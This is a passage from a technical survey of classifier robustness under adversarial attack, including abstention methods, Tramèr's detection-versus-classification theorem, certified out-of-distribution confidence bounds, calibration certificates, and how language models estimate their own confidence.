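With a weight of 1, CARL gave a wrong answer on fewer than 2% of unaltered images. It also refused every sample of pure noise, without being trained to. With a weight of 1/2, it refused none of the noise, so this behaviour depends on how heavily training penalises errors under attack.

CARL and the simple margin rule both had to refuse almost half of all ordinary images to keep successful attacks below 15%. CARL did only slightly better than the margin rule on CIFAR-10, but it answers much faster because it doesn't have to attack each input first. Testing with several attacks also revealed more failures than testing with one. Against CARL with a weight of 1, the best single attack succeeded on 30.1% of images, and the six attacks together succeeded on 35.8%.

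Training a network with an extra class for refusals can also help with ordinary calibration. *Socrates Loss*, by Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, adds an "unknown" class whose predictions influence the loss and control a penalty for uncertainty. The method is meant to learn classification and calibration together, without the unstable two-phase training that some earlier methods need. On four benchmark datasets, it trained more stably and balanced accuracy and calibration better. The abstract mentions no test on adversarial inputs, so these results are evidence only about average confidence.

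### Restoring CLIP's uncertainty under attack

CLIP was usually more certain on attacked images than on clean ones. Lu and colleagues tried to correct this by retraining its image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. They treat CLIP's output as a Dirichlet distribution, with one positive number for each class:

$$\alpha_k = \exp\!\Big(\frac{s_k + 1}{\tau'}\Big)$$

where $s_k$ is the similarity between the image and the description of class $k$, and $\tau'$ is fixed at 0.07. The total of these numbers, which a softmax discards, indicates how much evidence the model has. The training objective is

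$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(\text{Dir}(\alpha_{adv})\,\|\,\text{Dir}(\alpha)\big)$$

The first term rewards the correct label on the attacked image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution for the attacked image differs from the one for the original.

Unlike CCAT's objective, this one trains the model to treat an attacked image as it treats the original. A perfectly trained model would give both images the same answer with the same confidence, so it would not flag the attack.

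Averaged over 16 datasets, accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255 rose from 0.5% to 30.6%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 64.5% to 54.2%. The best earlier method was about as robust, at 30.5%, but classified only 49.9% of clean images correctly. In a separate test with a budget of 2/255, the retrained model was also better calibrated under attack than the competing methods. Comparing whole Dirichlet distributions seems to matter, because accuracy on clean images was only about 45% when Lu and colleagues compared softmax probabilities instead.

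The method failed on satellite images, where clean accuracy dropped from 42.7% to 19.3% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3%. Lu and colleagues attribute this to CLIP handling such images poorly to begin with, which left little for the training to preserve. The main tests used strong white-box attacks designed to change the predicted label, not adaptive attacks designed to also keep the uncertainty low.

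### The cost of refusing

Laidlaw and Feizi argue that a system often doesn't need the right answer to be safe. A diagnostic model can flag a case for further tests, and a car that can't identify an object can avoid it, stop under control or hand over to a person. These options are all better than acting on a wrong label, and they require only that the model detect its own uncertainty.

Goodfellow accepts that refusing to classify an input is better than misclassifying it, but considers refusal an unsatisfying solution because a spammer could still gain from messages that a filter refuses to classify. People aren't confused by adversarial examples, so Goodfellow thinks the goal should be to classify them correctly.

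Which argument is stronger depends on what happens after a refusal. Refusal protects against attackers who need a specific wrong answer, if the fallback is safe, but it can help those who only want to disrupt the system. If a mail system delivers every message its filter can't classify, the spam gets through. If it holds those messages for a person to check, the spammer gets nothing through directly but can create a lot of work. An attacker who wants a particular false diagnosis gains little when a refusal leads to another test, but someone who only wants to stop traffic can succeed by causing the sign classifiers in cars to reject their inputs.

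Most studies have nevertheless not penalised models for refusing attacked images. Chen and colleagues object that this rewards models for refusing very slightly altered images that they could have classified. They instead count a refusal as an error if the change was small. The table compares losses on CIFAR-10 when attacks can change images by up to 8/255, first counting only refusals of unaltered images as errors, and then also counting refusals of images changed by up to 5% of that limit.

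| Method | Only refusals of unaltered images count | Refusals of tiny changes also count |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 |
| Adversarial training with rectified confidence | 0.512 | 0.513 |
| Trained rejection class | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 |
| Consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR) | 0.433 | 0.433 |

The attacker could make CCAT either give a wrong answer or refuse by making a tiny change to any test image. This follows from CCAT's design, which lowers the target confidence to 64% when a change uses 5% of the budget. On CIFAR-10, such a change is less than half a step in pixel value, too small for an ordinary image file to store. But a full step uses 12.5% of the budget and lowers the target to about 34%, so it would probably trigger refusals too.

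Chen and colleagues propose CPR, a version of the margin rule that Laidlaw and Feizi used for comparison. CPR runs a short PGD search around each input and rejects it if the label changes. The margin is about 1.4/255, small enough to keep 95% of correct answers on unaltered images.

A simple case shows how this can improve on a classifier that always answers. Suppose every image is at least three quarters of the budget away from the decision boundary, and the system refuses anything within a quarter of the budget of that boundary. A change of up to half the budget leaves the image outside the refusal zone, so the system still classifies it correctly. A larger change may carry the image across the boundary, but by no more than a quarter of the budget, so the system refuses. No attack within the budget produces a wrong answer. Without the option to refuse, the same classifier would be wrong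 whenever an attack pushed an image across the boundary.

Real images are often closer to the boundary than that. CPR's loss of 0.433 was the lowest in the comparison, but it means attacks still succeeded on more than four images in ten. Doubling the budget to 16/255 raised the loss to 0.829. Chen and colleagues designed several adaptive attacks against CPR, including one that searches for an image whose wrong label survives the PGD check. They had to approximate the gradients through that check, which can weaken an attack. CCAT also held up well against its designers' attacks before other researchers improved on them.

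## Proofs of what a model can and cannot recognise

Experiments cannot rule out that a stronger attack would defeat CPR, but a proof can cover every attack of a stated kind, including ones nobody has invented yet. Several proofs show that a model can have low confidence on inputs far from its training data. Another shows that detecting small adversarial changes is about as hard as classifying images correctly despite them.

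### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if computing time doesn't matter, a classifier that can detect changes to an image up to a given size can be turned into one that classifies images correctly despite changes up to half that size. This limits how much easier detection can be than classification, an advantage many researchers have assumed it has.

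A classifier in this proof always gives a label. Its robust risk at distance $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs that some change within that distance can get misclassified:

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \leq \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{f(\hat{x}) \neq y\}\Big]$$

Here $d$ is a measure of distance, $\hat{x}$ is the altered input, and $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk.

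A detector $g$ may also reject an input, written $\bot$. Its robust risk is

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat{x}) \leq \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\{g(x) \neq y \ \text{ or } \ g(\hat{x}) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}\Big]$$

The detector may reject the altered image, but it must label the original correctly. Otherwise, a model that rejected every input would get a perfect score. A classifier that rejects inputs below a confidence threshold is also a detector, so the theorem applies to any network trained to give low confidence on adversarial inputs.

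Suppose a detector has robust risk $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon$. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that handles an input $\hat{x}$ as follows.

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that input.
3. If no such input exists, guess.

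This classifier has a robust risk of at most $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon/2$. To see why, take an image $x$ on which the detector is robust, and let an attacker move it by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to $\hat{x}$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is right, because $\hat{x}$ is well within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search must succeed, because $x$ itself lies within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts $x$. The search may come across some other accepted input $x'$ first, but the triangle inequality gives

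$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

So $x'$ is also within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, where every label the detector gives is right. The new classifier is therefore right wherever the detector was robust.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a code can detect a certain number of errors in a message, it can correct half as many. For example, if a sender transmits each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. The receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three flipped bits to turn one valid message into the other, but can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. The original image corresponds to a valid message, and the attacker's change corresponds to the errors.

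### From a classifier to a detector

Conversely, a classifier with a robust risk of $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon/2$ becomes a detector with a robust risk of at most $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it uses the margin rule behind CPR with a margin of $\varepsilon/2$ and a perfect search.

Suppose the detector gives a wrong label to some $\hat{x}$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Since it rejects any input that has a differently labelled input within $\varepsilon/2$, every input within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ must have the same wrong label. This includes the midpoint between $x$ and $\hat{x}$, which is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, so the classifier was not robust on $x$. Tramèr states the theorem for any distance, but this step needs a midpoint. A midpoint exists under the usual limits on pixel changes, but not under every distance measure. For example, if distance is the number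 of altered pixels and two images differ in three pixels, no image is halfway between them.

This construction lowers accuracy on ordinary images, because the detector also rejects unaltered images that lie near a boundary. It accepts and correctly labels exactly those images on which the classifier is robust. Laidlaw and Feizi's results fit this closely. Their rule with a margin of 8/255 correctly labelled 49.7% of unaltered images, and the underlying network correctly labelled 49.1% under their attacks of that size.

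### What published detectors implied

Suppose a paper reports a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255. By the theorem, one can turn this detector into a classifier with 90% robust accuracy against changes of up to 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% against changes of that size. Specialists would have been suspicious of a claim of 90% for a classifier, and Tramèr argues that they should be equally suspicious of the claim for the detector.

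Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Most papers did not report the robust risk with rejection, so Tramèr calculated an upper bound by adding the rates of ordinary mistakes, false alarms and missed attacks. For one CIFAR-10 detector from 2021, these were 5%, 20% and 19%, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The sum may count some inputs twice, so the implied accuracy tends to understate what a paper claimed.

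The claims made for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any known one. The table lists five of the detectors, and the fourth is one of the two exceptions.

| Data | Detector's budget | Claimed robust accuracy with rejection | Best known classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Euclidean length 8.9 | At least 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
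| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | At least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | At least 66% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel | At least 76% | 30% |

The MNIST claim can't be right. A perturbation of Euclidean length 8.9 is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could replace one digit with another. The detector's designers had tested it with an adaptive attack, but evidently a weak one. Most of the other papers had tested only fixed attacks. Feinman and colleagues' detector is also among the twelve, and Carlini and Wagner had already evaded it before Tramèr did the calculations.

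Certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically guaranteed, fit the theorem well. One certified classifier had a robust accuracy of 39% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, which implies that a slow detector exists with the same robust accuracy at 8/255. A separately designed, efficient certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the classifier reached 33% and the efficient detector 32%.

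### Limits of the reduction

Tramèr's classifier is far too slow to use, because searching every input near $\hat{x}$ for one that a neural network accepts is intractable. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast detector for which every equally robust classifier is slow.

Tramèr thinks this is unlikely to help, because robust classifiers don't seem to be limited by computing power. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images and still do much worse on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data. The construction needs no more training data than the detector did, so if slow methods can't produce better classifiers from the same data, an impressive detector would be just as surprising as an impressive classifier. The proof doesn't establish this last point, which depends on a judgement about current methods.

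The theorem also covers only changes within a fixed distance of a correctly classified original. It doesn't apply to stickers that cover part of a picture, because the usual measure of their size, the number of adjacent pixels they cover, does not obey the triangle inequality. It doesn't apply to fooling images either, because they have no original. A system that can safely refuse to answer may still withstand changes twice as large as one that must always answer, which is a useful gain.

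### Abstaining after seeing the test inputs

Tramèr's detector follows a fixed rule, which the attacker can study in advance. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) give the learner the attacker's unlabelled inputs before it chooses which to reject. But they also let the attacker submit any input, however far it is from the training data.

Suppose the task is to learn an interval on a line, where points inside the interval are positive. The training data have positives at 4, 5 and 6 and negatives at 2 and 9, so one end of the interval must lie between 2 and 4 and the other between 6 and 9. A learner that declines to classify inputs in those two gaps will never make a mistake.

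If every training example is negative, the interval could lie in any gap between them, and an attacker could put thousands of test points in that gap. A learner that fixes its rule before seeing the test points would have to reject every gap or risk being wrong on all of those points. A learner that sees the test points first can detect that an unusually large number of them fall in a single gap and reject only that gap.

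Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to any class $C$ of two-way classifiers. It finds a classifier $h$ in $C$ that makes no mistakes on the training data, then looks for another classifier in $C$ that agrees with $h$ on all the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs. Rejectron rejects every input on which the two disagree. It repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such classifier disagrees with $h$ on more than a small share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs.

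Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the correct labelling is one of the classifiers in $C$. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $\epsilon$ of the test inputs and Rejectron had accepted those inputs, the correct labelling would be a classifier in $C$ that disagrees with $h$ on them, so Rejectron could not have stopped. Rejectron also never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs from the same source as the training data.

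With $n$ training examples and $n$ test inputs, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, Rejectron's errors make up at most a share $\epsilon^*$ of the test inputs, where

$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Rejectron would also reject at most a share $\epsilon^*$ of the inputs as they were before the attacker changed any. The number $d$ is the VC dimension of $C$, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in $C$ can label in every possible way. With $d = 10$ and a million examples of each kind, $\epsilon^*$ is about 2%. If an attacker replaced 30% of the test inputs, Rejectron would reject at most 32% of them. Any limit on rejections must depend on how much the attacker changed, because a learner may have to reject everything if the attacker changed every input.

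The proof makes the demanding assumption that the correct labelling belongs to $C$ and stays the same between training and use. The algorithm also needs a procedure that finds the classifier in $C$ with the fewest errors on any set of examples, which is hard to do when the classifiers are neural networks. If even the best classifier in $C$ is wrong on 1% of inputs, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and rejections lower than something on the order of 10%.

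Large networks also have too high a VC dimension $d$ for the bound to help. With a million examples, $\epsilon^*$ exceeds 100% once $d$ passes about 24,000, and modern image networks have a far higher $d$. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can do much better. Halving the combined rate of errors and rejections takes about four times as many examples, compared with twice as many in ordinary learning.

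In a small experiment, a classifier was trained on lower-case handwritten letters, and the test set was then filled with repeated copies of letters it had misclassified, as a spammer might do. In another, the test set included capital letters. A version of the algorithm that needs no training labels kept accuracy high, and most of what it rejected was either repeated copies or capital letters.

Rejectron's guarantee doesn't conflict with Tramèr's theorem, because Rejectron chooses its rule for one batch, after the attack. The rule may be wrong about inputs outside that batch, so Tramèr's search could not rely on it. Needing a batch also limits where Rejectron can be used. An offensive-image filter can go back over a day's uploads, but a self-driving car has to classify each image immediately.

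### Low confidence far from the data

Hein and colleagues had proved that ReLU networks become certain far from their training data, while the confidence of RBF networks fades. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, get the fading behaviour from a ReLU network by adding two density estimates to it. One, $p(x \mid \text{in})$, measures how common an input is among the training images, and the other, $p(x \mid \text{out})$, how common it is among images in general. With $K$ classes, the combined probability of class $k$ is

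$$p_k(x) = \frac{p_k^{\text{net}}(x)\, p(x \mid \text{in}) + \frac{1}{K}\, p(x \mid \text{out})}{p(x \mid \text{in}) + p(x \mid \text{out})}$$

where $p_k^{\text{net}}$ is the network's own softmax output. The formula mixes the network's answer with an even split, according to which source is likelier to have produced the input. It lowers the confidence without changing the order of the classes.

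Suppose there are ten classes and the network is 100% confident. The combined confidence is 99.1% if the input is 99 times as likely under the training density as under the general density, 55% if the two densities are equal, and 10.9% if the training density is a hundredth of the general density.

Both densities are sums of bell-shaped curves, and the curves for images in general must be wider than those for the training data. Wider curves fall more slowly, so the training density becomes negligible by comparison as an input moves away from the training data. Meinke and Hein prove that the confidence approaches $1/K$, an even split among the $K$ classes, and calculate a distance beyond which it is almost that low. They also bound the confidence throughout a ball around a given input. They searched for confident errors in other published methods within balls around random noise where their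 own model's confidence provably stayed below 1.1 times an even split. Each of those methods failed on at least one dataset.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, bound the confidence without estimating densities or retraining. They treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain, with a Gaussian distribution that has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If $\phi(x)$ is the output of the layers below, the score of a two-class network becomes approximately

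$$z(x) = \frac{\mu^\top \phi(x)}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\, \phi(x)^\top \Sigma\, \phi(x)}}$$

Far along any ray from the origin, $\phi(x)$ grows in proportion to the distance. The numerator grows at the same rate, and so does the square root below it, so the score levels off instead of growing for ever. The confidence in the limit is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

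where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a score into a probability and $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of the weights in the direction where they are least uncertain.

A bound below 100% can still be close to 100%. If $\|\mu\|$ is 2 and the smallest variance is 4, the bound is 83%, but if the smallest variance is 0.04, it is above 99.9999%. Increasing the variance lowers the bound, but it also lowers confidence on ordinary images. Kristiadi and colleagues looked for a setting that gave high confidence on real images and low confidence on noise.

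The theorem covers only two classes, so networks with more classes were tested by experiment. The experiments measured the networks' average confidence on random noise multiplied by 2,000, which put it far outside the range of valid images.

| Training data | Ordinary network, test images | Ordinary network, scaled noise | Bayesian last layer, test images | Bayesian last layer, scaled noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
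| MNIST | 99.2% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| SVHN | 98.5% | 98.7% | 93.2% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 98.7% | 92.8% | 17.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2% | 99.5% | 74.6% | 5.9% |

The method worked on three datasets and failed on MNIST, where treating every layer as uncertain lowered the figure to 55.6%. Kristiadi and colleagues take the results as a sign that the theory carries over to many classes, but the failure on MNIST shows that it doesn't do so reliably. Classifying the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds with the method, 1.2 seconds without it, and at least 100 seconds with versions that covered every layer.

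### Guarantees around unfamiliar pictures

A real attacker is more likely to start from a picture of some other object than from noise multiplied by 2,000. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein found that Meinke and Hein's earlier bounds gave no useful guarantee around such pictures when an attacker could change every pixel slightly. They trained networks to have provably low confidence on these slightly changed pictures.

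Their method, GOOD, uses interval bound propagation, which tracks the range of values that each unit in a network can take. Suppose a unit computes $2a - 3b$, and an attacker can move $a$ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and $b$ from 0.1 to 0.3. The result is at most 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1, or 0.9, and at least 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3, or −0.1. After a ReLU, the range is 0 to 0.9. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper limit $u_{kl}$ on how far the logit of class $k$ can lead that of class $l$, and the probability of class $k$ is then at most

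$$\frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-u_{kl}}}$$

For example, if none of ten classes can outscore another by more than 1, the confidence can't exceed 23.2%. The ranges get looser with every layer because the method ignores how units depend on each other, so training has to keep the ranges tight. Bitterwolf and colleagues minimised the limits for 50 million assorted web pictures while training the network normally on its own task. The resulting CIFAR-10 network provably gave every class less than 22.7% confidence on one photograph of a chimpanzee, however an attacker altered it within a budget of 0.01.

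The table gives the AUROC for using the model's confidence to separate unfamiliar pictures from ordinary test images. The guaranteed AUROC assumes that the model's confidence on every unfamiliar picture reaches its proven upper limit.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar pictures | Budget per pixel | No attack | Strongest attack found | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.780 |
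| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.03 | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.01 | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |

The house-number network has a nearly perfect guarantee. The CIFAR-10 network's guarantee is 0.953 for random noise but worse than guessing for photographs of other objects. A network trained with ACET scored 0.745 on the same photographs under attack, well above GOOD's 0.482, but it has no guarantee, so a better attack could lower its score. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein later used better attacks to break two published defences of this type (*Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, 2021).

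GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks, which limits their accuracy and rules out tasks like ImageNet. Meinke and colleagues avoid this by splitting the work. A small certified network estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input belongs to the task at all, and a separate classifier of any design chooses the label. They mix the classifier's answer with an even split, much as Meinke and Hein did, so the confidence within the budget is at most

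$$\frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\hat{x}} q(\hat{x}) + \frac{1}{K}$$

With ten classes and a certified limit of 20% on $q$, the confidence can't exceed 28%, even if an attacker fully controls the classifier's own output. The last layer of the small network has only negative weights, so large activations lower $q$, which also prevents high confidence far from the data. Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy.

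### Conditions for having no adversarial examples

Yarin Gal and Lewis Smith prove in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* that two properties together would rule out both fooling images and adversarial examples. They count only confident errors, so an altered image that gets the wrong label with low confidence isn't an adversarial example under their definition.

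The model must be built so that its output stays the same under every transformation that leaves the class unchanged, such as moving a digit sideways. It must also have low confidence on any input far from the training examples and their transformed versions. The proof assumes that the model has no training error and a continuous output, and that no input in the training data has two different labels.

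A continuous output can't change much within a small enough distance of a training example, so the model stays correct nearby. The built-in transformations extend this protection to all valid inputs that resemble the training examples. The model has low confidence everywhere else. Without the transformations, a model could meet the confidence condition trivially by rejecting everything except exact copies of its training data.

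The paper illustrates this with an artificial task in which the two classes are spheres, one inside the other. Other researchers had trained an ordinary network on 50 million points from the spheres and still found adversarial examples on them. A model whose output can't change under rotation needs only one training point from each sphere, because that point can be rotated to every other point on its sphere.

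The conditions are more useful for explaining adversarial examples than for building a robust classifier, because nobody can list all the transformations that turn one photograph of a cat into another. Engineers can approximate uncertainty that rises away from the training data, and in some cases prove that a model has it. But working out which changes to a picture leave its class the same is most of the problem of building a robust classifier.

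### Certificates for calibration

The guarantees so far apply to one input at a time. Emde and colleagues showed that attacks can distort a classifier's confidence without changing its labels, and they tried to bound the calibration error that any such attack can cause. They start from a certified classifier, which guarantees for each image that no change within a Euclidean radius $R$ will alter the predicted label or move the confidence outside a range from $l$ to $u$.

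The worst case is easy to calculate for the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. An attacker does most harm by moving every right answer to $l$ and every wrong one to $u$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{right}} (1-l_n)^2 + \sum_{\text{wrong}} u_n^2\Big]$$

Suppose a classifier makes one right prediction with confidence between 0.6 and 0.9, and one wrong prediction with confidence between 0.5 and 0.8. The worst possible score is (0.16 + 0.64)/2, or 0.40. This limit is exact for these ranges because the classifier reaches it when its confidence is 0.6 on the right prediction and 0.8 on the wrong one.

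Expected calibration error (ECE) is harder to bound because a small change in a confidence can move it to a different bin, where its error may cancel another prediction's error or add to it. Emde and colleagues express the choice of bins and confidences as an optimisation problem and solve it approximately. The solver may not reach the true maximum, so its answer is an estimate of the worst case, not a proven bound. The table shows these estimates for CIFAR-10 networks and the share of predictions that are provably right at each radius.

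| Radius | Provably right | Worst calibration error, adversarial training | Worst calibration error, after calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.2 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| 0.5 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.0 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

These radii are small. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by one step of 1/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.217, and an attack of about that size could raise the calibration error to more than a quarter. The last column shows results for networks that Emde and colleagues trained further on attacks designed to damage calibration. This training helped mainly at the larger radii and hardly at all on ImageNet. The calculation covers only images whose label the classifier can certify at the given radius, so it leaves out the most fragile ones.

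The solver finishes in minutes, but the certificates for the individual images take a lot of computation. They come from randomised smoothing, which runs the network on many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and combines its answers. Emde and colleagues used 100,000 copies of each image.

*CalCErt*, the method for medical images, needs no noisy copies and no retraining. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and limits the calibration error in bin $k$ after a change of length up to $R$ by

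$$\text{Cal}_k + \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m_k}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}} + L_k R$$

where $\text{Cal}_k$ is the error measured on unaltered images, $m_k$ is the number of images in the bin and $\alpha$ is 0.05. $L_k$ is the steepest slope of the confidence at any of those images. A bin with 200 images, a measured error of 0.05 and a slope of 1 gets a limit of about 0.25 at a radius of 0.1, the only radius in the tests.

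This is not a strict proof, because the slope at an image is a poor guide to how steep the confidence becomes a short distance away. The middle term allows for chance variation in a limited sample, but not for the accuracy lost when an attack changes labels. In tests with vision transformers on eight medical datasets, the actual error stayed below the limit in 90 to 99% of bins. The limit held less often on three datasets whose test scans differed from the earlier ones, and for a ResNet-18 under some attacks it held in only 23% of bins. The limits were also loose, often differing from the actual error by 0.3 to 0.5.

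### Why the results are consistent

Tramèr's theorem and the guarantees of low confidence are compatible because they apply to different inputs. If an attacker makes small changes to an image of static, the result is still static, so a model can give low confidence to every image in that neighbourhood without rejecting anything it should accept. But the neighbourhood of a panda photograph contains the photograph and harmless variants, such as versions with a little camera noise. A detector has to accept these and reject the adversarial variants next to them.

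Tramèr's construction depends on the requirement that the detector accept the original panda, because a search that starts from the altered picture can then get back to an image with the right label. Static has no right label, so a detector that rejects it can't be turned into a better classifier this way.

Certifying low confidence on unfamiliar images reduces accuracy less than certifying labels does. Bitterwolf and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had provably low confidence around many unfamiliar images, yet it classified 90.1% of ordinary images correctly, the same as an ordinary network of similar design. An earlier network that used the same interval method to certify its *labels*, against slightly smaller perturbations of 2/255, classified only 71.2% correctly. Meinke and colleagues leave altered versions of ordinary images out of their guarantee because robustness on those images is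 known to reduce accuracy.

Experiments without guarantees show the same division. CCAT did far better against fooling images than against small changes to photographs. A Bayesian last layer can limit confidence far from the data, but Feng and colleagues defeated Bayesian networks with small changes to ordinary images.

There is no sharp line between the two cases. A handwritten letter is unfamiliar to a digit classifier, but an "l" can look just like a 1, and an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can strengthen the resemblance. GOOD separated unaltered letters from digits almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.990, but its guaranteed AUROC under attack was only 0.033.

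## Language models that report their own confidence

A language model is also a classifier. At each step it applies a softmax to tens of thousands of logits, one for each token (a word or part of a word) that it could write next, so it can be overconfident in the same way as an image network. Unlike the networks discussed so far, it can take a question about its own knowledge as input. A user can ask how sure it is, and researchers can train it to predict whether its answer will be right.

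### Reading a language model's confidence

The measure of confidence that takes the least compute is the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. This probability depends on the answer's wording as well as its content. If a model divides its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington", at least one wording gets 50% or less, even if the model assigns no probability to any other person. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter.

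Another measure of confidence is agreement among repeated answers. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the confidence is the share of answers that agree in meaning. If eight answers out of ten name Washington, the confidence is 80%. However, generating ten answers takes ten times as much computation as generating one.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activity whether the model's answer is right. Training one requires labelled examples and access to that activity, which users of commercial models rarely have. Verbal confidence requires neither, because the user asks the model to state its confidence as a number along with its answer.

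A language model's report of its own confidence comes closer to self-knowledge than an image classifier's softmax score. The softmax score only compares the classes with each other, whereas the report can estimate how likely the answer is to be true. If Washington is the best of several poor candidates, a language model can answer "Washington" and add that it is 20% sure.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that verbal confidence is just more generated text, from a model that has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right. This fairly describes how such a model learns to write "I am 90% sure", but the number may still be informative, depending on how well it predicts correct answers.

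### Judging answers and predicting knowledge

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested models from the AI company Anthropic with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models' token probabilities were well calibrated. When the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got much worse. The 52-billion-parameter model chose this option too rarely, even after seeing five worked examples, so giving a model a way to reject every answer does not ensure that it will do so when it should.

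The researchers then had each model answer open questions, showed it each question again with its proposed answer, and asked it whether the answer was "True" or "False". The probability the model gave to "True" is called P(True). With a few worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. Without examples, the scores mostly stayed near 50%. Showing a model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them helped more on tasks with short answers than on tasks with long ones.

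Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge than answers from larger ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model has difficulty judging its own answers because they lie close to its boundary between valid and invalid, or because it is overconfident about them.

They also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. A model answered each trivia question 30 times, and the share of correct answers was the training target. The table shows the AUROC for using P(IK) to separate questions that the largest model usually answered correctly from the others.

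| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and code |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The model trained only on trivia did better than guessing on every new task, but its confidence scores were often far off. It gave nearly every story-completion question a low score. On the word problems, which neither version had trained on, it was mostly underconfident, while the version with broader training was overconfident.

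P(IK), a model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer to a question, might measure how hard the question is for any model rather than what this particular model knows. To test this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different texts. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. The difference was small, so the models may have learned mostly to predict how hard questions are in general.

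### Why models guess

Even if models have some information about what they know, they don't write "I don't know" as often as one would expect. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and grading discourage this answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

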